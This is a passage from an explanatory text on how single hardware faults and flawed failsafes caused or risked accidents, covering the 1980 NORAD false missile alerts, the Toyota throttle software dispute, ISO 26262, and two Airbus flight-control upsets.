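Those satellites and radars sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and passed the results to three other command posts. These were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

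NORAD constantly sent test messages to these posts to check that the lines were open. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), states that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A minicomputer called a communications multiplexer assembled them. One of its chips, a standard part that stores four bits, began to turn some of the zeros into 2s, at random places in the message and for different command posts at different times. In the usual character codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one wrong bit can turn "000" into "002" or "200".

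The result was a properly formatted warning of an attack, and no part of the system compared it with the data NORAD's main computer had supplied. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, attributed the June failures to "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". A checksum would have exposed the change if the computer had calculated it before the message reached the faulty chip.

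Staff at NORAD could not see the error either. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, explains that data reached NORAD's own screens by a route that bypassed the multiplexer. Those screens never showed the error, and NORAD had no display of the data it sent to others.

The chip cost 46 cents, and its fault was intermittent. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Engineers found silver tarnish on the chip's pins, but four analyses ruled out the tarnish as a cause. Ford Aerospace, which carried out one of the analyses, concluded that the chip was responsible. Some of the false counts contained a 9 or a 6, which random 2s do not explain.

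### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert over something so brief, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The chip failed again six days later. The table combines accounts by the Department of Defense and by Hart and Goldwater with clock times from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper. Its times are in minutes after the first threatening display, which appeared at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

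| Minutes | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles launched from submarines; 18 seconds later the number begins to climb, and it soon reaches 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| Before 6 | SAC's display clears; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
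| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference call of the command posts; his display then shows 220 land-based missiles that have all already hit |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 18 | The last false counts disappear |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
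| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The first call was a missile display conference, which brought together the duty officers. The command posts held 1,544 of these in 1979 for events that posed no threat. A threat assessment conference was much rarer and brought in senior commanders such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

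The duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference six minutes after the false counts had stopped. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off precautions, so the Pacific Command launched its aircraft, which stayed up for several hours. A fact sheet that the national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), circulated two days later adds that the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off near Washington before the Pentagon told it to hold.

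### The second alarm

After the first alarm, programmers added a "software trap" that was supposed to recognise the error and stop false data from going out. The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open so that they could overrule a false display at once. NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault and find its source.

On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back, and the software trap missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, even though the telephone line was open and NORAD was looking for this error. NORAD declared the data false after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. False counts kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC did not end its alert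 until minute 17.

GAO lists the 6 June call among the threat assessment conferences. This is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, places the call below that level.

### Which safeguards were independent of the chip

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had concluded the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

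The sensors were the best safeguard. Infrared satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles were connected directly to all four command posts, so their data never passed through the multiplexer. They also relied on different physics, since the satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and the radars tracked the missile itself. However, the northern radars that would track land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display attributed 2,020 missiles to those radars, SAC could not check the radar data itself. It had to rely on what NORAD told it and on the satellites, which should have detected those launches too.

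NORAD's own screens, which showed no attack in June 1980, did not depend on the failed chip, but they did depend on the main computer. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack had entered NORAD's live system during a software test. The same false attack appeared simultaneously at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, so comparing screens would not have revealed the error. Direct sensor data contradicted the computer, as it did in June 1980, and the alarm ended.

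The inconsistent displays of June 1980 were therefore mostly luck. Nobody had designed them as a safeguard, and they appeared only because the chip corrupted each message differently. If the chip had put the same 2s in every message, the three command posts would have seen matching attacks. Such contradictions are a serious problem for a voting system, as the boiler controllers showed, but here they helped because people could compare the numbers by telephone and see that they made no sense together.

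Human judgement prevented the alerts from going further. No computer could order an attack, and the officers correctly concluded that none was under way. But their judgement depended on good information from another source, and it did not prevent the initial alert to the crews. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack, and on both days he did so within two minutes, while the sensors showed nothing.

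### What the military changed

NORAD switched from the faulty minicomputer to a backup with completely different hardware and software. The differences made it less likely that one defect would affect both machines, but the switch temporarily left staff without some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

The most direct repair was to change the test message so that it reported only the state of the line. It no longer had fields for missile counts, so a stray digit could not turn it into a warning. If a message with missile counts went out, an alarm would now sound at NORAD. New programs traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input, and the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman helped add a cyclic redundancy check, a strong form of checksum. NORAD also got a display of its outgoing messages, and its commander had to release every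 warning.

The military also changed its procedures so that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Under the old rule, either source alone was enough, which produced extra false alarms, as the boiler's separate failsafes did. Requiring confirmation reduces false alarms but makes a slow or missed response to a real attack more likely. The military had accepted the old rule because of this risk, since a submarine-launched missile could destroy bombers on the ground within minutes.

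These repairs dealt with the causes investigators had found. In September 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its earlier false reports, but that "the false events have not stopped".

### Did the layers work?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "the total system worked properly" because people correctly judged the erroneous data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They considered SAC's alert prudent, since starting engines commits nobody to an attack and senior leaders would still have to make many further decisions. Brown (1980) went further in *False Missile Alerts*, telling Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes and that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause.

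The record supports the senators' narrower claim. No SAC aircraft even taxied, and each command post had evidence against the warning from the start. Brown's claim about every future alert is much harder to accept. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 147 missile display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none led to a missile attack conference. But if each had carried a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 147 without one. Most of those events were much easier to judge than a report of 2,020 missiles. Brown had written six days earlier that the incidents weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

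On 3 June, the incident continued for another half an hour after the officers decided that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after that decision. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, but did not answer the question.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, is more pessimistic in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argues that redundant safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail by making it more complicated and harder to understand, and that they encourage people to trust the system too much. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the false alarms were "normal accidents", which are to be expected in a system this complex, and officials avoided that conclusion by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape.

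Several details of June 1980 fit his argument. The constant test message was a safety feature, and without it the chip would have had no row of zeros to corrupt. The threat assessment conference was another safeguard, and convening it to calm things down led a command aircraft to take off. The auditors also blamed procedures and software design rather than the chip. Chips were bound to fail occasionally, and the designers had let one failure produce a convincing attack warning.

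However, the direct sensor links were also a form of redundancy. They duplicated information that NORAD already supplied, and they gave officers their strongest reason to reject the false counts. The links could not pass on the chip's error because they bypassed the multiplexer, which the test message went through. The June 1980 incident is therefore better evidence for caution in how designers add safeguards than for a case against redundancy in general.

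The evidence on false confidence is mixed. After the alarm of November 1979, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of "complacency" about false alerts, and Brown's promise that people would catch all of them is the kind of belief Sagan criticises. But Brown also warned Carter to expect another false alert from an unrelated malfunction, and the military made extensive repairs, so they probably did not think the system was foolproof.

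Sagan also argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The events of June cannot confirm this, but such a coincidence is plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the first alarm, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one led the Americans to convene a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the satellites would have detected real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the numbers on their screens.

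## The dispute over bit flips in Toyota's electronic throttle

In October 2013 a software engineer, Michael Barr, told an Oklahoma jury that one flipped bit in a 2005 Toyota Camry could leave the throttle stuck open and also disable most of the software meant to close it. He said most of the car's failsafes were not separate from the parts they were meant to guard against. In June 1980, by contrast, officers could dismiss false missile warnings because the satellites' data bypassed the failed chip. Two years before Barr testified, NASA engineers had studied the same throttle and found no electronic fault that explained drivers' reports of unintended acceleration.

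The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the dispute mixes three questions. There is fairly good evidence that such a fault path exists in the software, but demonstrations on cars cover only part of it, and the evidence that it caused the crash that led to the trial is weak.

### How the throttle controller works

In older cars a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable in the 2002 Camry with sensors, a computer and a motor, according to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). Two sensors measure the pedal's position. Their voltages differ by a fixed amount, so a fault that affects both is less likely to look like a valid reading. The main processor converts the readings into a throttle angle, and the motor turns the valve to that angle.

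The motor gets power only while a second, monitoring processor also permits it. If either processor resets, the motor loses power and springs return the valve to a position slightly more open than idle. The springs make a loss of power safe, as the spring on the boiler's gas valve does.

The main processor has five failsafe modes. Three are "limp home" modes for different pedal faults. If one pedal sensor fails, for example, the software limits the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle, out of a range of 84 degrees. The fourth mode cuts fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute when either sensor shows a released pedal, however far the throttle is open. The fifth shuts off the engine.

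The main processor's software consists of 24 tasks, which an operating system runs in turn. To catch corrupted data, the programmers stored some variables twice, the second time with every bit inverted. If the copies stop matching, the program uses a default value. Each processor has a watchdog timer, and the processors exchange regular signals so that each can detect if the other stops. NASA understood that both processors also had error-correcting memory.

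### What NASA tested and what it could not rule out

NASA began the study in March 2010 at the request of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The team counted 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas, among the 426,911 complaints NHTSA received about all makes of car from 2000 to 2010. Such reports were rare, typically about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. They rose after publicity, but not consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

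The software engineers spent four months examining the more than 280,000 lines of code in the 2005 four-cylinder Camry. They ran automatic checkers on the code, searched its logic for dangerous sequences of events, and built simulations that they compared with real cars. Other engineers tested six Camrys whose owners had filed complaints. They exposed the cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened.

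No car reproduced the large throttle openings drivers had described. NASA identified two ways the electronics might cause them without storing a trouble code, the fault record a mechanic can read. In one, both pedal sensors fail in a way that imitates a pressed pedal. In the other, the main processor opens the throttle by itself while still controlling fuel and ignition properly, resetting its watchdog and communicating normally with the monitoring processor. The engineers found nothing in the code that would cause this second failure.

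NASA investigators found a hardware fault that weakened a failsafe. In one car's pedal, a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two sensor outputs. NASA reproduced the short circuit in a 2005 Camry. If it formed while the car was running, the computer detected it and entered limp-home mode. But after the driver switched the car off and on again, a slow press of the pedal could give full throttle without the brake override that limp-home mode provides. If someone had also cleared the trouble codes, the codes did not return. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, so this fault alone could not cause a runaway, but it could leave the car exposed to a second fault with no warning to the driver.

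NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that its failure to find proof did not rule them out. The cars kept no record of what the software was doing before an event. The team could not demonstrate corruption of the software's internal data, and its argument against cosmic rays as a cause relied on the design's protections, including the error-correcting memory and the duplicated variables.

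Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less cautious. In February 2011 he said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period" (quoted in *Embedded Expert*, 2013, a press report on the later trial).

### One bit and Task X

Barr's team had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony in *Bookout v. Toyota*, Barr reported that the main processor's working memory had no error correction and that Toyota's programmers had not kept a second copy of several critical variables. He added that NASA believed the programmers had copied every critical variable. But NASA's report describes copies for only "a subset of software data", although its engineers did think this subset included the throttle variables.

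The most important gap was in the operating system's own data, which includes one bit for each task that records whether the task should run. If that bit flips, the operating system stops running the task but keeps running the others.

Barr concentrated on a task identified in the slides only as Task X. Every 8 milliseconds, it calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position and stored the result in a variable, which a separate task read to drive the motor. If Task X stopped, the variable kept its last value, the motor held the throttle there, and the accelerator pedal no longer had any effect. The variable had no second copy either. While Task X was running, it would overwrite a bit flip in the variable within 8 milliseconds, but after it stopped, a wrong value would remain.

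The failsafes should have caught this. The table lists where each one ran and why, in Barr's analysis, it could fail to catch a stopped Task X.

| Failsafe | Where it ran | Effect of a stopped Task X |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated variables | Main processor | No copies of the operating system's task data or the throttle variable |
| Five failsafe modes | Task X | All stop with the task |
| Watchdog timer | Main processor | The software keeps resetting it |
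| Three "system guards" | Monitoring processor | They check the motor's response, not what the driver wants |
| Brake echo check | Monitoring processor | Acts only when the driver presses or releases the brake |

Most of the trouble codes also depended on Task X, so the fault that stopped the failsafe modes would usually leave no record.

NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog, while Barr found that a timer interrupt did. A timer interrupt is a routine that the hardware triggers at fixed intervals, even if some tasks have stopped. In either case, the watchdog would probably miss a stopped Task X. A stopped task uses no processor time, so the lowest-priority task would still run and reset the watchdog.

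Barr was a witness for the plaintiffs, and outside engineers cannot check his reading of Toyota's code because it is confidential. But Toyota could have quickly settled whether a memory chip has error correction, which is a simple matter of fact. Barr's slides list the memory protections, the watchdog and the failsafe modes among the subjects on which Toyota's expert had not rebutted him. Barr also notes in the slides that NASA never received the code for the monitoring processor. Denso, a supplier, had written that code, and Toyota did not have a copy.

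A cosmic ray could stop Task X by flipping a single bit, but this is extremely unlikely. At the rate IBM measured at sea level in 1992, cosmic rays would flip any particular bit about 1.4 times in a trillion hours. Across a million cars, each running for an hour a day, the bit that keeps Task X running would flip about once in 2,000 years. Even if a thousand bits were equally critical, one would flip only about once every two years, whereas drivers of a million cars would typically file about ten complaints of unintended acceleration a year.

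The calculation is rough because it leaves out electrical disturbances and flips inside the processor, and because the Camry had a different type of memory. Software bugs could also corrupt the same data, and Barr reported several. He calculated that the stack, a region of memory where programs keep temporary data, could become 94 per cent full, against the 41 per cent Toyota had told NASA. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite the operating system's data. Cosmic rays alone would therefore explain very few of the complaints, and Barr never claimed they were the only cause.

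### What the tests on cars showed

Engineers working on the lawsuits deliberately stopped tasks in real Camrys. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, Task X stopped, the throttle stuck, and the car accelerated past 90. No failsafe acted for 30 seconds. Barr also listed the effect of stopping each of the 24 tasks. For 15 of them, at least one test on a car produced no response from any failsafe, and the watchdog caught only one.

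These tests confirm that the failsafe modes stopped when Task X stopped. Because the engineers stopped the task themselves, the tests do not show how often it stops in ordinary driving or whether a bit flip has ever stopped it.

They also show that whether a failsafe acted depended on the position of the brake pedal when Task X stopped. The brake echo check compared the two processors' information about the pedal. If the driver pressed or released the brake after the task had stopped, the check detected the mismatch and cut the throttle, then stalled the engine. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, even lightly, the check did nothing until the driver released it completely. In a test of this second case at about 45 miles per hour, more than 30 seconds passed without any failsafe acting.

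This makes the claim about a single bit less alarming. One flip that stops Task X while the driver is accelerating can leave the throttle open, but the driver will probably press the brake, and the check should then cut the throttle. Barr objected that a failsafe should not depend on the driver and that this one was not fully reliable.

If the driver is already braking, the check does nothing. But a braking driver has normally released the accelerator, so the last throttle angle that Task X stored would be close to idle. For the engine to race, something must also change the throttle variable, or the driver must be pressing both pedals. Barr answered that one corruption event can damage several variables, "like ricocheting bullets". That is plausible for a software bug that overwrites a block of memory, but much less likely for a particle, which usually flips one bit or a few adjacent bits.

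### From a stopped task to the crash

The trial concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed while Jean Bookout was driving, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr could not identify the specific software defect and did not claim to. Restarting the car clears the fault, and the software kept no record of it. He argued by elimination. Another expert had calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, and a witness described an alert driver using the brakes. Inspections had found no mechanical problem, and photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal. Barr concluded that Task X had more likely than not stopped without any failsafe detecting it.

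Skid marks supported the testimony about braking. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Esdale, told the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away". But the marks do not show what the throttle was doing.

Barr's account also requires the driver to have pumped the brake without ever fully releasing it. The Camry's brakes used engine vacuum to multiply the force of the driver's foot about five times. NASA explained that with the throttle wide open, two or three presses use up the vacuum, and the car becomes much harder to stop. But if the driver had fully released the pedal between presses, the brake echo check should have cut the throttle. Barr cited another expert's opinion that many people pump the brake without fully releasing it, so the sequence is possible, but he had no data from the car to confirm it. His theory of the crash depends on both this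 sequence and an open throttle during braking, so it has little direct support.

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) reports that Toyota blamed driver error. Toyota's technical replies were about the layers of protection. After NASA's report, a Toyota executive told WardsAuto that the throttle was "well-designed and well-tested". Toyota's expert in the lawsuits described the brake echo check as a deliberate failsafe for this kind of fault. Barr replied that nobody would design a failsafe that works only after a braking driver lifts a foot from the brake. Ishii, a Toyota engineer, accepted in a deposition that all car software has bugs and said the issue was whether a bug was important.

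In a separate federal case, Barr described another bug that he thought could open the throttle wide. According to the court's order in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), Toyota asked the court to strike the supplemental report describing the bug because his first report had not mentioned it. Toyota's objection was procedural, so it doesn't show whether Barr was right about the software.

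*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reported that the Oklahoma jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The jury decided that the company had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled hours later for an undisclosed amount, before the jury could set punitive damages, and no appeal court reviewed the evidence. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) reported that about 500 personal injury cases were still pending. The verdict does not establish that a bit flipped in Bookout's car, because a civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and the evidence in this case included extensive criticism of Toyota's engineering practices.

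### Failsafes that share a task, a memory or a processor

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who wrote *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?*, also testified for the plaintiffs. His main argument is that no single fault containment region should be able to make a system unsafe, however unlikely the fault. This argument does not depend on what happened in the crash. He applies it to software too, arguing that one task should not handle both normal operation and the backup, because the backup is likely to be lost if the task fails. He also says a task should not monitor its own actions, because a task that gets an action wrong may well get the check wrong.

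If Barr read the code correctly, the Camry's failsafe modes broke this rule. The fuel cut slowed the engine by a different means from the throttle, which NASA counted as a strength, and it would have helped against a jammed valve. But Task X both controlled the throttle and decided when to cut the fuel, so the fuel cut could not help if Task X stopped.

Moving a failsafe to a different task removes that weakness but leaves others. Two tasks on one processor usually share memory, so an error in one can overwrite the other's data, and both depend on the operating system to run them. The risk is greater in a program with many global variables, which any task can change. The Camry's program had more than 11,000. A second processor avoids these problems, but only if it has enough information to check the first. Toyota's monitoring processor received the pedal signals and passed them on, but did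 not use them to calculate its own throttle angle.

Barr proposed adding a simple check to its program that would reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. At speed, the driver would barely notice the reset. The necessary signals were already present, and he put the extra cost per car at zero. The check would work even if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped.

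All of this was known by 2005. Koopman cites 1995 guidelines from MISRA, a British motor industry group, that advised designers to consider faults at the level of the whole module.

### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, first appeared in November 2011, too late to apply to the design of the 2005 Camry. It classes both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail, as dependent failures. Two parts have "freedom from interference" if neither can cause a dangerous cascading failure in the other. To count as independent, they must also be free of dangerous common-cause failures.

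The standard ranks hazards in four classes, A to D, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Class D has the strictest requirements. A designer can split a strict requirement between two parts, such as a throttle controller and a monitor, and develop each to a lower class, but only after showing that the two are sufficiently independent. A failsafe inside Task X could not qualify as independent of it.

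Software parts of different classes may share a processor if the designer shows freedom from interference. The standard lists three ways one program can disturb another: taking its processor time or blocking it, corrupting its memory, and sending it wrong data or none. Common defences include hardware that stops a task from writing outside its own memory, and watchdogs that check each task separately. If the designer does not show freedom from interference, all the software on the processor must be developed to the highest class that any part needs.

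ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. In class D, faults that can cause the hazard on their own should make up no more than 1 per cent of the total fault rate of the safety-related hardware. Of the rest, no more than 10 per cent should be latent, meaning that neither the car nor the driver detects them. The tin whisker that disabled limp-home mode without a warning would count as latent. The usual target for the overall rate is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. At that limit, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would have one such failure every 100 days. The standard mostly leaves dependent failures to engineering judgement, rather than giving them a number such as the beta factor.

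Koopman's rule is stricter than ISO 26262 because it tolerates no dangerous single fault and treats the whole chip as one region. He cites Kopetz's view that designers cannot eliminate every shared failure between two systems on the same chip. ISO 26262 allows a function and its failsafe to share a chip if the analysis of dependent failures supports it. A designer who followed Koopman would have moved the Camry's fuel cut to another processor. Under ISO 26262, the fuel cut might have stayed on the main processor, in a separate task with protected memory, if the designer could show that a fault in Task X would not stop it from working.

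## Two Airbus flight-control upsets, in 2008 and 2025

Airliners already follow the rule Koopman wanted for cars. Separate computers move an Airbus's control surfaces, separate sensor units supply them with data, and losing any one should be harmless. Yet in 2008 and again in 2025, an Airbus in cruise pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring people in the cabin.

Investigators traced the 2008 accident to a faulty sensor unit whose data got past a filter in the flight computers, but they never found what triggered the fault. After the 2025 incident, Airbus concluded that radiation could corrupt data in a flight computer running its latest software. Investigators have not yet established whether radiation caused the incident.

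### The filter on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply airspeed, altitude and the aircraft's orientation, began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots received many warnings, most of them false.

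Two minutes later the flight computers commanded the nose down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and a second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

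The important spikes were in the readings for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stops producing enough lift, so the flight computers lower the nose. A false high reading can therefore make the computers lower the nose, as designed, when the actual angle is safe.

The designers had expected occasional bad readings. The computers processed the three values as follows:

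1. They compared the three values with one another.
2. If all three agreed, they used the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
3. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the other two, they used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds.
4. After 1.2 seconds they went back to using current data.

Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 briefly sends 50. The computers use the memorised 2 degrees for 1.2 seconds, by which time the spike has gone. But if unit 1 sends a second spike just as that period ends, the computers can average 50 and 2 and respond as if the angle were 26 degrees. The filter handled single spikes and most series of spikes, failing only when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart.

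If the computers had always used the middle of the three values, a single faulty unit could not have made them use a badly wrong value, whatever the timing. For example, the middle of 2, 2 and 50 is 2. Averaging does have the advantage of smoothing out small differences between two sensors. More flight computers would not have helped, because each would have applied the same filter to the same data. Von Neumann's result did not apply because it holds only if the original design is correct, and this design was flawed.

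Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, but none of these exposed the weakness. The ATSB found that the designers had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit could do. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, this was the only known case in which the weakness changed an aircraft's path. That rate was within the certification limit for an event of this severity, but Airbus still redesigned the filter.

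Seat belts were a safeguard that did not depend on any of the electronics. At least 60 passengers were sitting with theirs unfastened, and people not wearing belts suffered more and worse injuries than those who were.

### Why a particle strike remained unproven

The ATSB worked out what the sensor unit had done wrong, but not why. The unit's processor module had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, so that an altitude value, for example, could be sent out labelled as an angle of attack. The unit's self-tests covered almost every other problem, but not this one. The unit marked its orientation data as invalid but sent out the false angles of attack as valid.

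Once the fault began, it continued until someone switched the unit off. The unit worked normally when engineers switched it on again. The bus chip that Driscoll described behaved the same way after a particle flipped a bit in one of its registers, so a particle strike was an obvious possible cause.

The investigators considered six kinds of trigger. Several lines of evidence led them to judge five unlikely: a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, physical conditions such as heat or vibration, and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval radio station near Learmonth. They had too little evidence to decide whether the sixth, a high-energy particle, was likely. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, wrongly reports that the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely.

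Barr had also argued by elimination in the Toyota case, but unlike the ATSB, he named the remaining cause as the probable one. The ATSB's caution seems right, because elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and nobody had found the exact mechanism.

The pattern of failures also suggests that more than chance was involved. The fault occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit, in 2006 and 2008. Even if each unit had run for 50,000 hours, there would have been about 2,560 units. If the fault affected units at random, the chance of any two of the three occurrences being in the same unit would be about 1 in 850.

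The ATSB therefore thought that a rare trigger had probably combined with a slight weakness in the hardware of a few units. A particle could still have been that trigger. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had not identified the weakness and could not remove it, so it improved the self-test to make the fault easier to detect.

### JetBlue flight 1230 and its elevator computers

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. Some early accounts gave the altitude loss as more than 14,000 feet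 in five minutes, but that figure probably describes the later descent towards the airport.

The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, recorded a pitch fault in the second elevator and aileron computer (ELAC 2), which the airline replaced.

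An aircraft's elevators, on the tail, raise and lower its nose, and its ailerons, on the wings, make it roll. On an A320 the sidesticks and the autopilot only send signals to computers, which move these surfaces. In normal flight ELAC 2 controls the elevators and ELAC 1 the ailerons. If ELAC 2 fails, ELAC 1 takes over the elevators as well. If both fail, another type of computer, which normally controls the spoilers on the wings, can move the elevators. As a last resort, the pilots can adjust the tailplane with a wheel that has a mechanical linkage.

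Each ELAC also has two channels with separate processors. One calculates the command for the control surface, while the other makes its own calculation and compares the results. If they differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the ELAC disconnects itself and the next computer takes over. In most cases, an ELAC that calculates a wrong value therefore stops sending commands. By Kopetz's rule, two units that fail this way are enough to survive one fault.

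The comparison must allow small differences because two healthy channels never agree exactly. A wrong command can therefore move a control surface briefly before the computer disconnects. The comparison also misses errors that both channels share, and it cannot protect a function that only one of them calculates.

### The recall of software L104

Four weeks after the incident, on 28 November, Airbus told airlines to remove the latest software, L104, from the ELAC B version of the computer. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) said the reason was that this combination of hardware and software was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem, nor did any software for another version, ELAC E.

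Airlines had to return to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. This took about three hours of labour. Technicians loaded L103+ into the two ELACs one after the other, or replaced both units where the computers could not accept new software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the change compulsory the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect just before midnight on 29 November and allowed an unmodified aircraft at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where technicians could do the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also issued an emergency order on 28 November. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), warns that the elevator movement could make it impossible to continue flying and land safely. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered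 aircraft of these types might need the change.

The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft worldwide. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that within days fewer than 100 still needed the work. The warning about structural damage came from an analysis of what a worse case might do. On flight 1230, the autopilot stayed on and recovered the aircraft by itself.

### How software can change the effect of a hardware fault

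Replacing a program can change the effects of particle strikes on a chip, though not their frequency. One reason is that the program affects how long a wrong value lasts. If the program recalculates a value every 10 milliseconds, a bit flip in that value lasts 5 milliseconds on average. If it stores the value at departure and uses it throughout a four-hour flight, the flip lasts two hours on average, more than a million times as long.

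New software may also increase the effect of a bit flip. Suppose an update adds a function that lowers the nose whenever a certain bit is 1. A flip in that memory cell could now lower the nose, while in the old version it might have done nothing. Peter Ladkin, a German computer scientist, raised a similar possibility in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a discussion on a system safety mailing list. He noted that a new instruction could, in theory, test stored state that is more exposed to particles than anything in earlier versions.

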